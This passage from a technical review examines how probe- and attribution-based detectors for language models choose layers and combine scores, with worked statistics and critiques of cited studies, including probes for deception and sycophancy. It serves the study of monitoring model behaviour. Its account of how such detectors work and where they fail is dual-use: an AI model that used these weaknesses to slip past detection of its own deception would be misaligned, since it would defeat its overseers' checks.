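They also looked for the layers where adding a probe's direction to the activations most affected the model's own judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour. The best block was layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two behaviours. For sycophancy and high-stakes requests, the best layer for detection is nine or ten layers after the end of the best block for intervention. A change at layer 6 can influence everything that later layers compute, but a probe works better when it reads the results of that computation.

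### The last five layers in Grad Detect

Kamat and colleagues write that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful gradient signal. Their evidence is an experiment in which they trained the classifier on gradients from only some of the layers. These are the averages over their eleven models, for telling correct from incorrect answers to TriviaQA questions:

| Layers used | Accuracy | Share of full accuracy | Share of the gain over guessing |
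| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 75.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Last five | 74.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| First five | 73.7% | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| None (guessing) | 50.0% | 65.9% | 0% |

The 97% appears to be a ratio of accuracies. That ratio is misleading because the classes are balanced, so random guessing would reach 66% of full accuracy. Subtracting the 50% expected from guessing gives $(74.9 - 50)/(75.8 - 50)$, or about 96%, for the last five layers. The same calculation gives about 92% for the first five. These shares add up to 188%, so they can't be portions of one total. The early and late layers mostly carry the same information. Kamat and colleagues give a better summary elsewhere in the paper, where they describe the signal as distributed across the network with a slight concentration in later layers.

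The early layers do well partly because the error signal that reaches them has already passed through every layer above. So the result for the first five layers doesn't show that those layers compute anything about whether an answer will be correct. Using the last five layers takes less computation, since the backward pass can stop once it has reached them.

The figures are also oddly regular. Keeping only the last 20 layers lowered performance by exactly 0.2 percentage points on each of the eleven models. The drop was exactly 0.5 points on every model when only the last ten layers were kept, and exactly 0.7 when only the first 20 were. Separate training runs on different models would normally vary more than this, so the figures are probably not independent measurements.

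### Peaks based on 50 passages

Yu and colleagues report that the layers most informative about whether a passage was in the training data vary from model to model. To save computation, they compared layers using only 50 of their 250 passages, 25 that were in the training data and 25 that were not. They say this is enough to identify the best layers reliably.

For a score that carries no information, the standard error of the AUROC is

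$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}},$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 25 of each, this is $\sqrt{51/7500}$, or about 0.08. The error is a little smaller when the true AUROC is higher, about 0.06 near 0.84 and 0.07 near 0.75. A measured value of 0.843 is therefore compatible with anything from about 0.73 to 0.95.

| Model | Best layer (AUROC) | Worst layer (AUROC) | Best layer in a later analysis |
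| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 (0.753) | 7 (0.313) | 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 (0.892) | 28 (0.273) | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 (0.902) | 1 (0.273) | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6 and 21 (0.843) | 27 (0.258) | 28 |

Yu and colleagues describe Llama's pattern as "scattered late", but its second-best layer, 15, has an AUROC only 0.034 below that of its best layer, 28, a difference of about half a standard error. When they later removed layers one at a time from the full detector, they named a different best layer for three of the four models. This later analysis covers only a subset of layers, which may have excluded some of the earlier peaks. Still, the new best layer for Qwen2.5 14B is right next to the worst layer on the original curve.

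They interpret the low value at layer 27 as a sign that the model actively suppresses the information there. But suppression wouldn't obviously produce an AUROC below 0.5, since a trained classifier can also use a reversed signal. If all 48 layers were uninformative and their errors independent, the chance of at least one value as low as 0.258 would be about 8%. Low values in all four models are harder to explain by chance alone, but cross-validation can also lower the scores. Leaving the held-out examples out of the training averages shifts those averages slightly away from them, so an uninformative feature tends to score below 0.5 on a small sample.

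The removal experiment is more informative than the curves. Removing any one layer lowered the AUROC by at most 0.006 and sometimes raised it, once by 0.069. Neighbouring layers evidently hold much the same information, as one would expect when each layer adds to a running total.

Yu and colleagues also added random noise to single layers and measured how well the detector still worked. Noise at layer 6 of Qwen2.5 14B reduced the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.648, while the same amount at layer 21 reduced it only to 0.929. They take this as causal evidence that layer 6 is involved. But noise at layer 6 also spreads to all the later layers that the detector reads, so the AUROC might have fallen just as far if the model wrote the information at layer 10. (Early noise isn't always so harmful, since the same amount at layer 5 of Mistral had no clear effect.)

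The best depth also depended on how they summarised the activations. When they used only the length of the difference between the activations with and without the passage, the best single layer was among the first six in seven of the nine models, whereas the curves above mostly peak later. This length may have reflected topic. On Mistral, the AUROC for lengths from several layers fell from 0.929 to 0.580 when the two groups of passages were matched by topic.

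### Choosing the best layer inflates the result

Suppose a researcher tests a probe on all 32 layers and reports the highest AUROC. Even if every layer is useless, some will score above 0.5 by chance. The largest of 32 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 2.07 standard errors above zero. With 50 test examples, the standard error is 0.082, so the best useless layer would have an expected AUROC of $0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.082$, or 0.67.

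| Test examples, half of them positive | Standard error for one layer | Expected best of 32 useless layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.082 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 0.041 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.013 | 0.53 |

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their errors are correlated, and picking the best layer inflates its AUROC less than it would if the layers were independent. If 32 uninformative layers behaved like eight independent ones, the expected best AUROC with 50 examples would be 0.62. Picking the best layer also inflates the AUROC when the layers are useful. If every layer had a true AUROC of 0.80, the best of 32 independent ones would appear to have about 0.93.

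EleutherAI's best layers have a mild form of this problem. The team picked the layer with the highest average AUROC on the test data, but used the same layer for all the question sets, which leaves less room for luck than picking a new layer for each.

The usual remedy is to choose the layer on a separate validation set and report its AUROC on test examples not used to choose it. In the example with useless layers, the best-scoring layer would still score about 0.67 on 50 validation examples, but it would average 0.50 on new examples. When data are scarce, cross-validation within the training set can replace the separate validation set. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layers this way, so the choice didn't inflate their test results.

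Choosing the layer on a validation set removes the inflation but doesn't guarantee a good choice. If the set is small, the choice is still mostly luck, which may be why Zhao and colleagues ended up probing token embeddings for errors in reasoning. The set also needs to resemble the data the detector will run on. Bajwa and Poesio's deception data couldn't distinguish between layers 11 and 20, yet the probes at layer 12 did much worse on the Roleplaying scenarios. Another layer might have done better, but the training data gave no way to tell.

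Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on each of six layers, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and averaged the probes with a training loss below 0.6 rather than choosing a single layer. Guessing on balanced classes gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the cutoff removes layers where the probe learned almost nothing. It also uses no test data.

### The belief point

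Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, propose a different criterion: the layer where a probe's score rises fastest. They call it the *belief point*. If $\bar S_\ell$ is the average of $w \cdot h_\ell$ over examples that have the property, with $w$ the probe's direction, the belief point is

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\, \big(\bar S_\ell - \bar S_{\ell-1}\big).$$

If $w$ is the same at every layer, the rise at a layer is exactly the average of $w \cdot (\mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell)$, because the layer adds only its attention and MLP outputs. The criterion is then a form of component attribution, with a whole layer as the component and the probe's score as the output. It picks the layer that adds the most along the probe's direction. This suits Palit and colleagues, who use it to decide where to build attribution graphs that explain a probe's score.

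It is less suitable for choosing where to put a detector, because it ignores the negative examples. Suppose positive examples have average scores of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11 over five layers, and negative ones have 0, 0, 0, 8 and 4. The positive scores rise fastest at layer 4, but the two classes are only 2 apart there and 7 apart at layer 5. The score can also rise because activations get longer with depth. Doubling the length of every activation doubles every score but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

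The results differ a lot between properties and models. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the belief point is layer 22 for toxic text and layer 14 for true statements. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, it is layer 14 for toxic text but layer 1 for true statements. It seems unlikely that a model could work out whether a statement is true by layer 1, when it has barely begun to combine the words. Palit and colleagues also removed the features that appeared in the probe's graph but not in the next-token graph. This left the average score for true statements in Llama unchanged at 0.11, but lowered the score for toxic text in Gemma from 102.5 to 41.3. The Llama result for true statements may mean that the probe's score never rose much at any layer, since the formula returns a layer even for a property that the model doesn't represent.

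## How scores are combined across dimensions, tokens, layers and signals

For a 100-token answer, a model with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations produces about 13 million numbers in the residual stream alone. A detector has to reduce them to one score, and the method of *aggregation* can matter more than the choice of signal. In one EleutherAI test on subtraction questions, attribution features from layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.505 for the same features combined over all layers.

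### Dimensions

Input attribution methods give each token a vector with one entry per embedding dimension. If a token's entries are (3, −3), they sum to 0, but the vector's length is $\sqrt{9+9} \approx 4.24$.

Summing a token's attribution entries across dimensions gives its net effect. With integrated gradients, the sums for all tokens add up to the total change in the output. But a token with entries (3, −3) gets the same sum as one with entries (0, 0), although the model may be using the first token in two ways that cancel. The Euclidean length of the entries distinguishes these two tokens but loses the sign of the effect. The two scores can also rank tokens differently. A token with entries (3, −3) scores lower than one with entries (1, 1) by sum (0 against 2) but higher by length (4.24 against 1.41).

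The length also depends on the axes used to describe the embedding. Suppose the gradient is (1, −1) and the embedding is (3, 3). Their elementwise products are (3, −3), which have a length of 4.24. After a 45-degree rotation of the axes, the gradient is (0, −1.41) and the embedding is (4.24, 0), so both products and the length are 0. The model still computes the same thing, and the sum is 0 in both cases. Since the axes of an embedding are mostly arbitrary, it is hard to say what the length measures. Snyder and colleagues used the length in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* because earlier work had found that it performed about as well as other reductions, or better.

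Component attribution can similarly record one effect per attention head or ten. In EleutherAI's tests with Mahalanobis distance, the average single-layer AUROC was 0.730 with one effect and 0.744 with ten, a slight improvement.

### Tokens

Detectors usually combine token scores by taking the mean, the maximum or the last token's score, or by learning a weight for each token with an attention-pooling probe. The best choice depends on which tokens contain the evidence.

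Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, whose scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a deceptive answer, one telling token averages 5 and the rest look normal. This raises the mean score by 0.05, which is half the mean's standard deviation of 0.1. The maximum works much better, because the highest score in an honest answer is typically about 2.5. An attention-pooling probe can do better still. If it gives the telling token a logit 5 higher than the others, that token gets a weight of $e^5/(e^5+99)$, or 0.60, instead of the 0.01 it has in the mean.

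The order changes if the evidence is spread out, for example if every token in a deceptive answer averages 0.3.

| Rule (AUROC) | One telling token | Evidence in every token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Last token | 1.00 if it is the telling one, otherwise 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Learned weights, if training finds the right ones | 1.00 | 0.98 |

With the maximum, longer texts also have more chances to produce a high score by accident. In this example, a threshold that flags 1% of honest 100-token answers would flag about 10% of honest 1,000-token answers.

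Bajwa and Poesio compared the mean, the last token and learned weights on Llama 3.1 8B, and their results fit this pattern fairly well. The stakes of a conversation depend on the whole situation. On real conversations, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 with the mean and 0.755 with learned weights, while both last-token probes scored about 0.69. They had first removed the template markers, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were the same in both classes. They also describe an earlier study of high-stakes requests that tested the maximum, which was not among the three best rules.

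For sycophancy, using the last token worked best and taking the mean worked worst. The replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", so a sycophantic reply differs from a candid one mainly in its final words. In one example, the attention-pooling probe put 38% of its weight on the answer token. A probe could also detect simple agreement with the professor most easily in the final words, so the last token's advantage may partly reflect that shortcut.

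For deception, the result depended on the type of probe. On the two new datasets combined, logistic regression scored 0.722 with the mean and 0.571 with the last token, but the difference-of-means probe reached 0.696 with the last token.

A researcher can also pick a token for its role in the answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model took a name from the prompt or from memory. If the model could supply the name without the passage, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to rely on memory; otherwise they left it in. The probes had higher F1 scores on the last token of the name (0.935 to 0.958) than on the first token of the answer (0.912 to 0.922).

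The first token is still more useful in practice. Brink and colleagues found the last token of the name by searching the answer for the expected name, which doesn't work when the model gives a wrong one. Every answer has a first token, and a probe can read it before the model has written the rest.

### Adding up layer scores

An anomaly detector has no labels from which to learn how much each layer should count. The simplest option is to score each layer separately and add up or average the scores. EleutherAI found that combining layers could help or harm a great deal. These are some of its results for Mistral 7B:

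| Features and anomaly score | Question set | Average AUROC of a single layer | All layers combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Population | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Hemisphere | 0.821 | 0.988 |
| Attribution (ten effects per head), Mahalanobis distance | Multiplication | 0.745 | 0.502 |
| Attribution (ten effects per head), Mahalanobis distance | Subtraction | 0.824 | 0.505 |
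| Attribution (ten effects per head), local outlier factor | Multiplication | 0.875 | 0.903 |
| Attribution (ten effects per head), local outlier factor | Subtraction | 0.880 | 0.937 |

Combining layers can help by averaging out their errors, but neighbouring layers share most of their content, which limits the gain. If 32 layers each have an AUROC of 0.64, their sum has an AUROC of 0.98 when their errors are independent, and 0.69 when the correlation between every pair of layers is 0.5.

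Averaging therefore probably doesn't explain the perfect score on Population. The layers there seem to have performed very unevenly, since a different anomaly score averaged 0.697 over all layers but reached 0.971 at layer 13. If the good layers also produced the largest differences in distance, they would have dominated the total.

The same mechanism can ruin a detector when the dominant layer doesn't separate anomalies from normal examples. Suppose one layer gives normal examples an average score of 10 and anomalies an average of 13, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, for an AUROC of 0.98. A second layer gives both groups an average of 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The difference of 3 is small compared with the second layer's variation, so summing the two scores lowers the AUROC to 0.52. Dividing each layer's score by its standard deviation on normal data before summing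 raises the AUROC to 0.93. This is still below the first layer's 0.98 because the uninformative second layer now has equal weight.

This may be what happened on multiplication and subtraction. EleutherAI doesn't explain how it combined the layers, so this is an inference, but the results with the local outlier factor support it. That factor is about 1 for a normal point in any layer, which keeps the layers on similar scales, and combining them improved the results for the same features. Mahalanobis distance doesn't keep the layers on similar scales. If one of the 320 attribution features in a layer hardly varies on easy questions, a modest change in it on a hard question can produce a very large distance.

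On average, combining layers raised the AUROC of activations with Mahalanobis distance from 0.739 to 0.871, which was better than any single layer. Johnston and colleagues report only 0.816 for that detector, possibly because the score comes from one layer. Their results for addition and Hemisphere list layer 25 as the best for this detector and give no combined score.

EleutherAI also tried joining the features from all layers into one list and computing a single distance. This did slightly worse on average than combining the scores, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.805 for attribution and 0.837 against 0.848 for probe shift. The effect varied widely, however. For attribution, joining the features raised the AUROC on Hemisphere from 0.666 to 0.850 but lowered it on modular addition from 0.815 to 0.483. A Mahalanobis distance over all 1,024 head effects requires estimating about 525,000 variances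 and covariances from the trusted examples, compared with 528 for the 32 effects in a single layer.

### Learning how much each layer counts

A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn a separate weight for each layer, and these weights can be negative. Yu and colleagues tested how much this matters when predicting whether a passage was in a model's training data. At each layer, they measured the length of the difference vector between the activations with and without the passage in the prompt, rather than a gradient norm. Over nine models, the mean AUROC was 0.590 when they averaged the lengths over layers, 0.686 with the best single layer, and 0.812 when a classifier received each layer's length as a separate input.

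Averaging across layers can hide a difference between familiar and unfamiliar passages. Suppose familiar passages have lengths of 2 and 1 in two layers, and unfamiliar ones have lengths of 1 and 2. Both average 1.5, but subtracting the second layer's length from the first gives 1 for familiar passages and −1 for unfamiliar ones. The 0.812 may partly reflect topic, since matching the passages by topic removed most of this signal on Mistral.

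Yu and colleagues also joined the full difference vectors from the selected layers and reduced them to a few main directions of variation. One direction gave a mean AUROC of 0.621, two gave 0.731, four gave 0.860 and eight gave 0.918. On one version of Qwen2.5 14B, the AUROC rose from 0.525 with two directions to 0.956 with four. Eight directions did better on average than one displacement score from each layer, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.836, so reducing each layer to one number before combining them evidently discarded useful information.

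Brink and colleagues learned the layer weights and the probe together. Their probe computes

$$s = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, (w \cdot h_\ell) + b,$$

where the weights $\alpha_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. Because every layer shares the same direction $w$, this adds only one parameter per layer. A separate direction for each of 32 layers would take about 131,000 parameters. The table compares the F1 scores of this probe with those of logistic regression on the last layer.

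| Model | First token of the answer: last layer | First token: learned weights | Last token of the name: last layer | Last token of the name: learned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.841 | 0.919 | 0.854 | 0.948 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.867 | 0.935 |

The paper reports a gain of 7 to 11 points, but the scores in its table differ by 5.4 to 9.4. More importantly, the comparison doesn't show that combining layers caused the gain. The learned weights are almost entirely on layers 10 to 24, with peaks between layers 14 and 21. A probe on one well-chosen middle layer might have improved on the last layer by nearly as much, but the paper doesn't report one for this dataset.

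Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network added at most 1.4 points and made the detector easier to fool. When the correct answer appeared in an unrelated passage, the linear probe scored 0.724 and the neural network scored 0.541.

Beaglehole and colleagues compared combined layers with the best single layer. They train a predictor on each layer, extract one or more directions from it, and project the layer's activations onto them. A final predictor uses the projections from all layers. Unlike the probe by Brink and colleagues, this method allows a concept to have a different direction in each layer. The table shows how often combining layers gave a higher F1 score than the best single layer on three benchmarks (harmful requests to agents, toxic prompts and false statements), with three models each.

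| Predictor in each layer | Final predictor | Combined layers did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | 8 of 9 (one tie) |
| Linear regression | Linear regression | 7 of 9 |
| Nonlinear method | Linear regression | 7 of 9 |
| Nonlinear method | Nonlinear method | 3 of 9 |

Combining layers usually helped when the final predictor was linear, though the size of the gain varied. For logistic regression on Llama 3.1 8B, F1 rose from 0.609 to 0.682 on toxic prompts but only from 0.872 to 0.874 on false statements. With a nonlinear final predictor, combining layers helped only on toxic prompts, perhaps because the more flexible predictor overfits.

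One of the largest gains from combining layers came when Beaglehole and colleagues took directions learned from hallucinated answers to questions and used them to detect hallucinations in general. The accuracy of logistic regression rose from 71.0% with a single layer to 81.8% with layers combined. Its single-layer F1 score was only 0.244, which implies that it detected roughly 14% of the hallucinations, compared with about 49% after combining layers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better threshold rather than a better ranking. They don't report AUROC, which would show whether the ranking improved.

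### Combining signals

Johnston and colleagues found that combining attribution and activation signals did not improve performance, even though the two do well on different question sets. The correlation between the AUROCs of an activation detector and an attribution detector was only 0.60.

EleutherAI combined the signals in two ways. The first merged the features before computing a Mahalanobis distance, and the second computed a distance for each signal and averaged the two distances.

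| Question set (AUROC) | Activations | Attribution | Merged features | Averaged scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.876 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Mean of nine sets | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.850 | 0.830 |

The merged features score within 0.01 AUROC of activations alone on seven of the nine sets, which is unsurprising because each layer supplies 4,096 activation entries and only 32 attribution effects. The averaged scores are within about 0.03 of attribution alone on seven of the nine sets, probably because the attribution distances varied more. One signal seems to have dominated in both cases, so neither experiment is a good test of whether the two complement each other. Picking the better signal for each question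 set would have given an average AUROC of 0.909, but an operator without labels wouldn't know which to pick.

Merging activations with gradient norms looks a little more promising. At layer 31, the merged features averaged 0.815 over the nine sets, compared with 0.736 for the gradient norm alone. But EleutherAI gives no result for activations alone at that layer using the same anomaly score, so the activations may account for the whole gain.

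Even a well-balanced combination may not help, because two signals can be partly independent without the weaker one adding anything. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between the class averages for two signals, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the signals among answers of the same class. If the scores are normally distributed, the best weighted sum has a separation of

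$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

If two signals have $d_1 = 2$ and $d_2 = 1.2$, their AUROCs are 0.92 and 0.80. With no correlation between them, the best combination has an AUROC of 0.95. With a correlation of 0.6, the best combination has $d = 2$, the same as the stronger signal alone, so the weaker signal's best weight is zero. At that correlation, a plain average of the two would lower the AUROC to 0.90.

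Each point in Johnston and colleagues' comparison is a question set and a layer, so the 0.60 they report is not this $\rho$. It shows that the two detectors tend to succeed on the same tasks, but not whether they make mistakes on the same answers. Predicting whether combining them would help requires the correlation between their scores on individual answers, computed separately for Alice and Bob.

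Training a classifier on labelled examples doesn't guarantee a good combination either. Snyder and colleagues trained one on all four of their signals, and its AUROC on the three larger models averaged 0.62, compared with 0.74 for MLP activations alone. A classifier that ignored the other three signals would have matched the 0.74, so this looks like a failure of training. The researchers suggest two causes, the much larger number of inputs and the mixture of two network types. The softmax probabilities alone supply one input for every token in the vocabulary, and each question set had at most 8,000 training questions.

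Combining signals has helped in some recent cases. Yu and colleagues gave a classifier both the displacement along one direction and the length of the difference vector. This beat each signal alone by more than 0.01 on five of nine models. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5 14B, where the two signals scored 0.840 and 0.846 separately and 0.910 together. The other four gains were between 0.01 and 0.04, which could be chance with only 250 passages. Both signals summarise the same vector, so the improvement may mean only that one number per layer was too few. Adding measures based on the model's output to the displacement scores hardly changed the mean AUROC (0.836 against 0.833).

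A clearer example from 2026 is Zhao and colleagues' attribution-graph classifier, which did best on arithmetic when it used all three groups of features. It had labels and a few summary features, so it could learn how much weight to give each feature.

Another way to combine two detectors is to flag an output only when both flag it. Their scores can be on different scales, because each detector has its own threshold. When Xu and colleagues required agreement in their 2023 study of translation, the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations rose from 45% with their attribution detector alone to 89% with both. However, requiring agreement lowers the hit rate. If two detectors each catch 70% of bad answers with 5% false alarms, and their errors are independent, requiring both cuts false alarms to 0.25% but catches only 49% of the bad answers.

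## Why attribution scores can fail as explanations

A detector needs only scores that differ between good and bad answers, but a score explains an answer to the extent that it predicts how changing the prompt or the model's activations would change that answer. For example, saying that an answer depended on the third word of the prompt, or on an attention head in layer 12, implies that changing the word or the head's output would change the answer. Researchers can check this by running the model again with the word replaced or the activation overwritten.

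### The baseline

Integrated gradients can mislead a user even on a linear model. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point (1, 4). With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 3 and 4, so the second input looks more important. With a baseline of (0, 3), they are 3 and 1, and the order reverses. Each pair correctly divides the change in output from its baseline to (1, 4) between the two inputs. But a user who wants to know which input has more effect when raised by 1 needs the coefficients, 3 and 1, and the first pair of scores ranks the inputs in the wrong order.

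With text, the baseline might be an all-zero embedding, a padding token or a neutral sentence, and each gives a different comparison. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tried two baselines on ordinary datasets, setting every feature either to zero or to its minimum. Scores computed with the zero baseline were generally worse at predicting the model's behaviour, though both were often close to guessing. They point out that a user can't know in advance which baseline suits a task without already knowing a lot about the data and the model.

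### Randomised weights

An older check tests whether the scores depend at all on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Sanity checks for saliency maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the attributions. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same picture, so those pictures can't have explained what the network had learned.

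A method that multiplies by the input can wrongly appear to fail the weight-randomisation test. In a photograph with a black background, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so the maps before and after randomisation share an outline even if the scores inside it have changed completely. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method explains the model. A method that scrambled the weights into arbitrary numbers would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

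### Complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues ask for more than dependence on the weights. They want to know whether a user who sees only the attribution scores can tell how the output responds to one feature near the current input. For instance, does the output rise or fall when the feature increases a little? Their theorem has four premises:

1. The method is *complete*, which means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline.
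2. The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
4. The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions with any chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

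Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises under mild conditions. SHAP is a popular method that averages a feature's effect over different subsets of the other features.

An example with one feature shows why the premises cause trouble. The feature has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and the user asks about the range from 0.9 to 1.1. In that range, one model computes $f(x) = x$, which rises, and another computes $f(x) = 2 - x$, which falls. Both output 1 at $x = 1$. Below that range, each model follows a straight line from an output of 0 at $x = 0$ to its output at $x = 0.9$, which is 0.9 for the first model and 1.1 for the second. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ in both models. A user who takes a positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output is therefore right about the first model but wrong about the second.

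The score depends on an arbitrary choice of where the line starts. Both models get a score of 5 if it starts at −4 instead of 0, and a score of 0 if it starts at 1. With many features, one can add up functions of this kind, and by linearity each feature keeps the score it had alone.

The theorem states the result in terms of *specificity* and *sensitivity*. Here these are the chances that the user correctly identifies a rising model and a falling model, each in the worst case. For any rule based on the scores,

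$$\mathrm{Specificity} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The same holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as a model that ignores a feature and one that responds to it. A SHAP score near zero therefore does not justify concluding that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers used such scores to conclude that certain entry criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the estimated benefit of the treatment.

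The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or attribution patching, because neither is complete. For small enough changes to a feature, the plain gradient does identify whether the output responds. Attribution patching fails for reasons the theorem doesn't address.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorem concerns the worst model in a class, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection with a result about averages and with experiments.

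For the averages, they consider models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a user who guesses from the sign of the score whether the output rises or falls at $x = 1$. They report that the guess is wrong more than a quarter of the time. For example, with $n = 2$ and $a = 1$, the output rises at $x = 1$ with a slope of 1. But if the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is the output at $x = 1$, which is 0, minus the average baseline output of 0.6. The score is therefore $-0.6$, and the user wrongly guesses that the output falls.

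This result is weaker than it looks because its proof assumes that the baseline values average 0, a condition the statement of the result omits. If the baseline is instead the single point 0.77, its square is also about 0.6, but the guess is wrong only about 2% of the time. The choice of baseline accounts for nearly all of the failure in this example.

The experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data (such as credit applications) and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect on the output with the attribution scores. In almost every test, integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as random guessing, both at predicting whether the output would rise and at identifying the features it was sensitive to. On tabular data, the plain gradient and two other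 local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing, though this is a hard test because changing a single pixel barely affects the output.

None of these networks was a language model, and the question doesn't apply to text in quite the same way. People who study prompts usually want to know what happens when a different word appears, which is a large change in the embedding rather than a tiny shift. Completeness guarantees that if every token moves to its baseline at once, the output changes by the sum of the scores. It doesn't guarantee that moving one token alone changes the output by that token's score, as the earlier example of two redundant inputs showed.

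### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users state the question precisely and then run the model enough times to find out. To learn whether the output responds to a feature, a user can try random values of the feature nearby and see whether the output moves. This never raises a false alarm. Suppose that the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, and that somewhere within a distance $\delta$ it changes by at least $\varepsilon$. The chance of noticing after $n$ tries is then

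$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, and five tries give a 92% chance of at least one success. The formula seems to hold only if the change doesn't peak at the very edge of the range. If it does peak there, each try succeeds with probability 0.2, and a 90% chance takes 11 tries. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 evaluations.

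For prompts, testing each word's effect directly can take no more compute than estimating it with integrated gradients. Integrated gradients needs about 100 forward passes for one output token, and the same number is enough to delete each word of a 100-word prompt in turn and record what happens. Deleting one word at a time can miss words that are redundant with each other. Finding those means deleting words in pairs, which would take 4,950 more runs.

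### Retraining and correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, which concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the first has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
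- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues, which is a rule about sums.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another may produce a model that relies more on the ratio. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other. If it places income first, a stable ranking has to do the same for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

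Caraker and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The central theorem needs no assumption beyond the existence of two models with opposite orders. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its definitions but not that the definitions capture what users need. It was still useful here, since the translation revealed two inconsistencies in the researchers' original assumptions. (Their summary of earlier work contains another error. They write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity incompatible, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both.)

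The instability is common in practice. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that changed between training runs. The paper's formulas for the size of the instability are less reliable. At a correlation of 0.9, they predict that a boosted-tree model will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

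The proposed remedy is to average the attributions over 25 or more retrained models and report a tie where the order isn't consistent. This is too expensive for a large language model. But someone who wants to explain one particular model doesn't need a stable ranking, because the results of other training runs don't matter to them. The theorem is more of a problem for general claims based on a single model, such as that models of a certain kind rely mainly on a certain feature.

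### Estimates of activation patching

Component attribution can be checked against a clearer standard, activation patching, which measures the effect of changing an internal part of the model. Attribution patching only estimates that effect. The $R^2$ of 0.27 comes from Syed and colleagues' comparison of the two methods on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions.

They also report that the best-fitting line between the two sets of scores has a slope of 0.53. This low slope mostly reflects scatter, although they take it as a sign that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and the correlation is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so the estimates and the true effects must have almost the same spread. Overestimation is better established for a few of the largest scores.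 When the researchers gradually moved one of the activations with these scores from its original value to its replacement, the effect on the output levelled off, so the gradient at the starting point overestimated the change.

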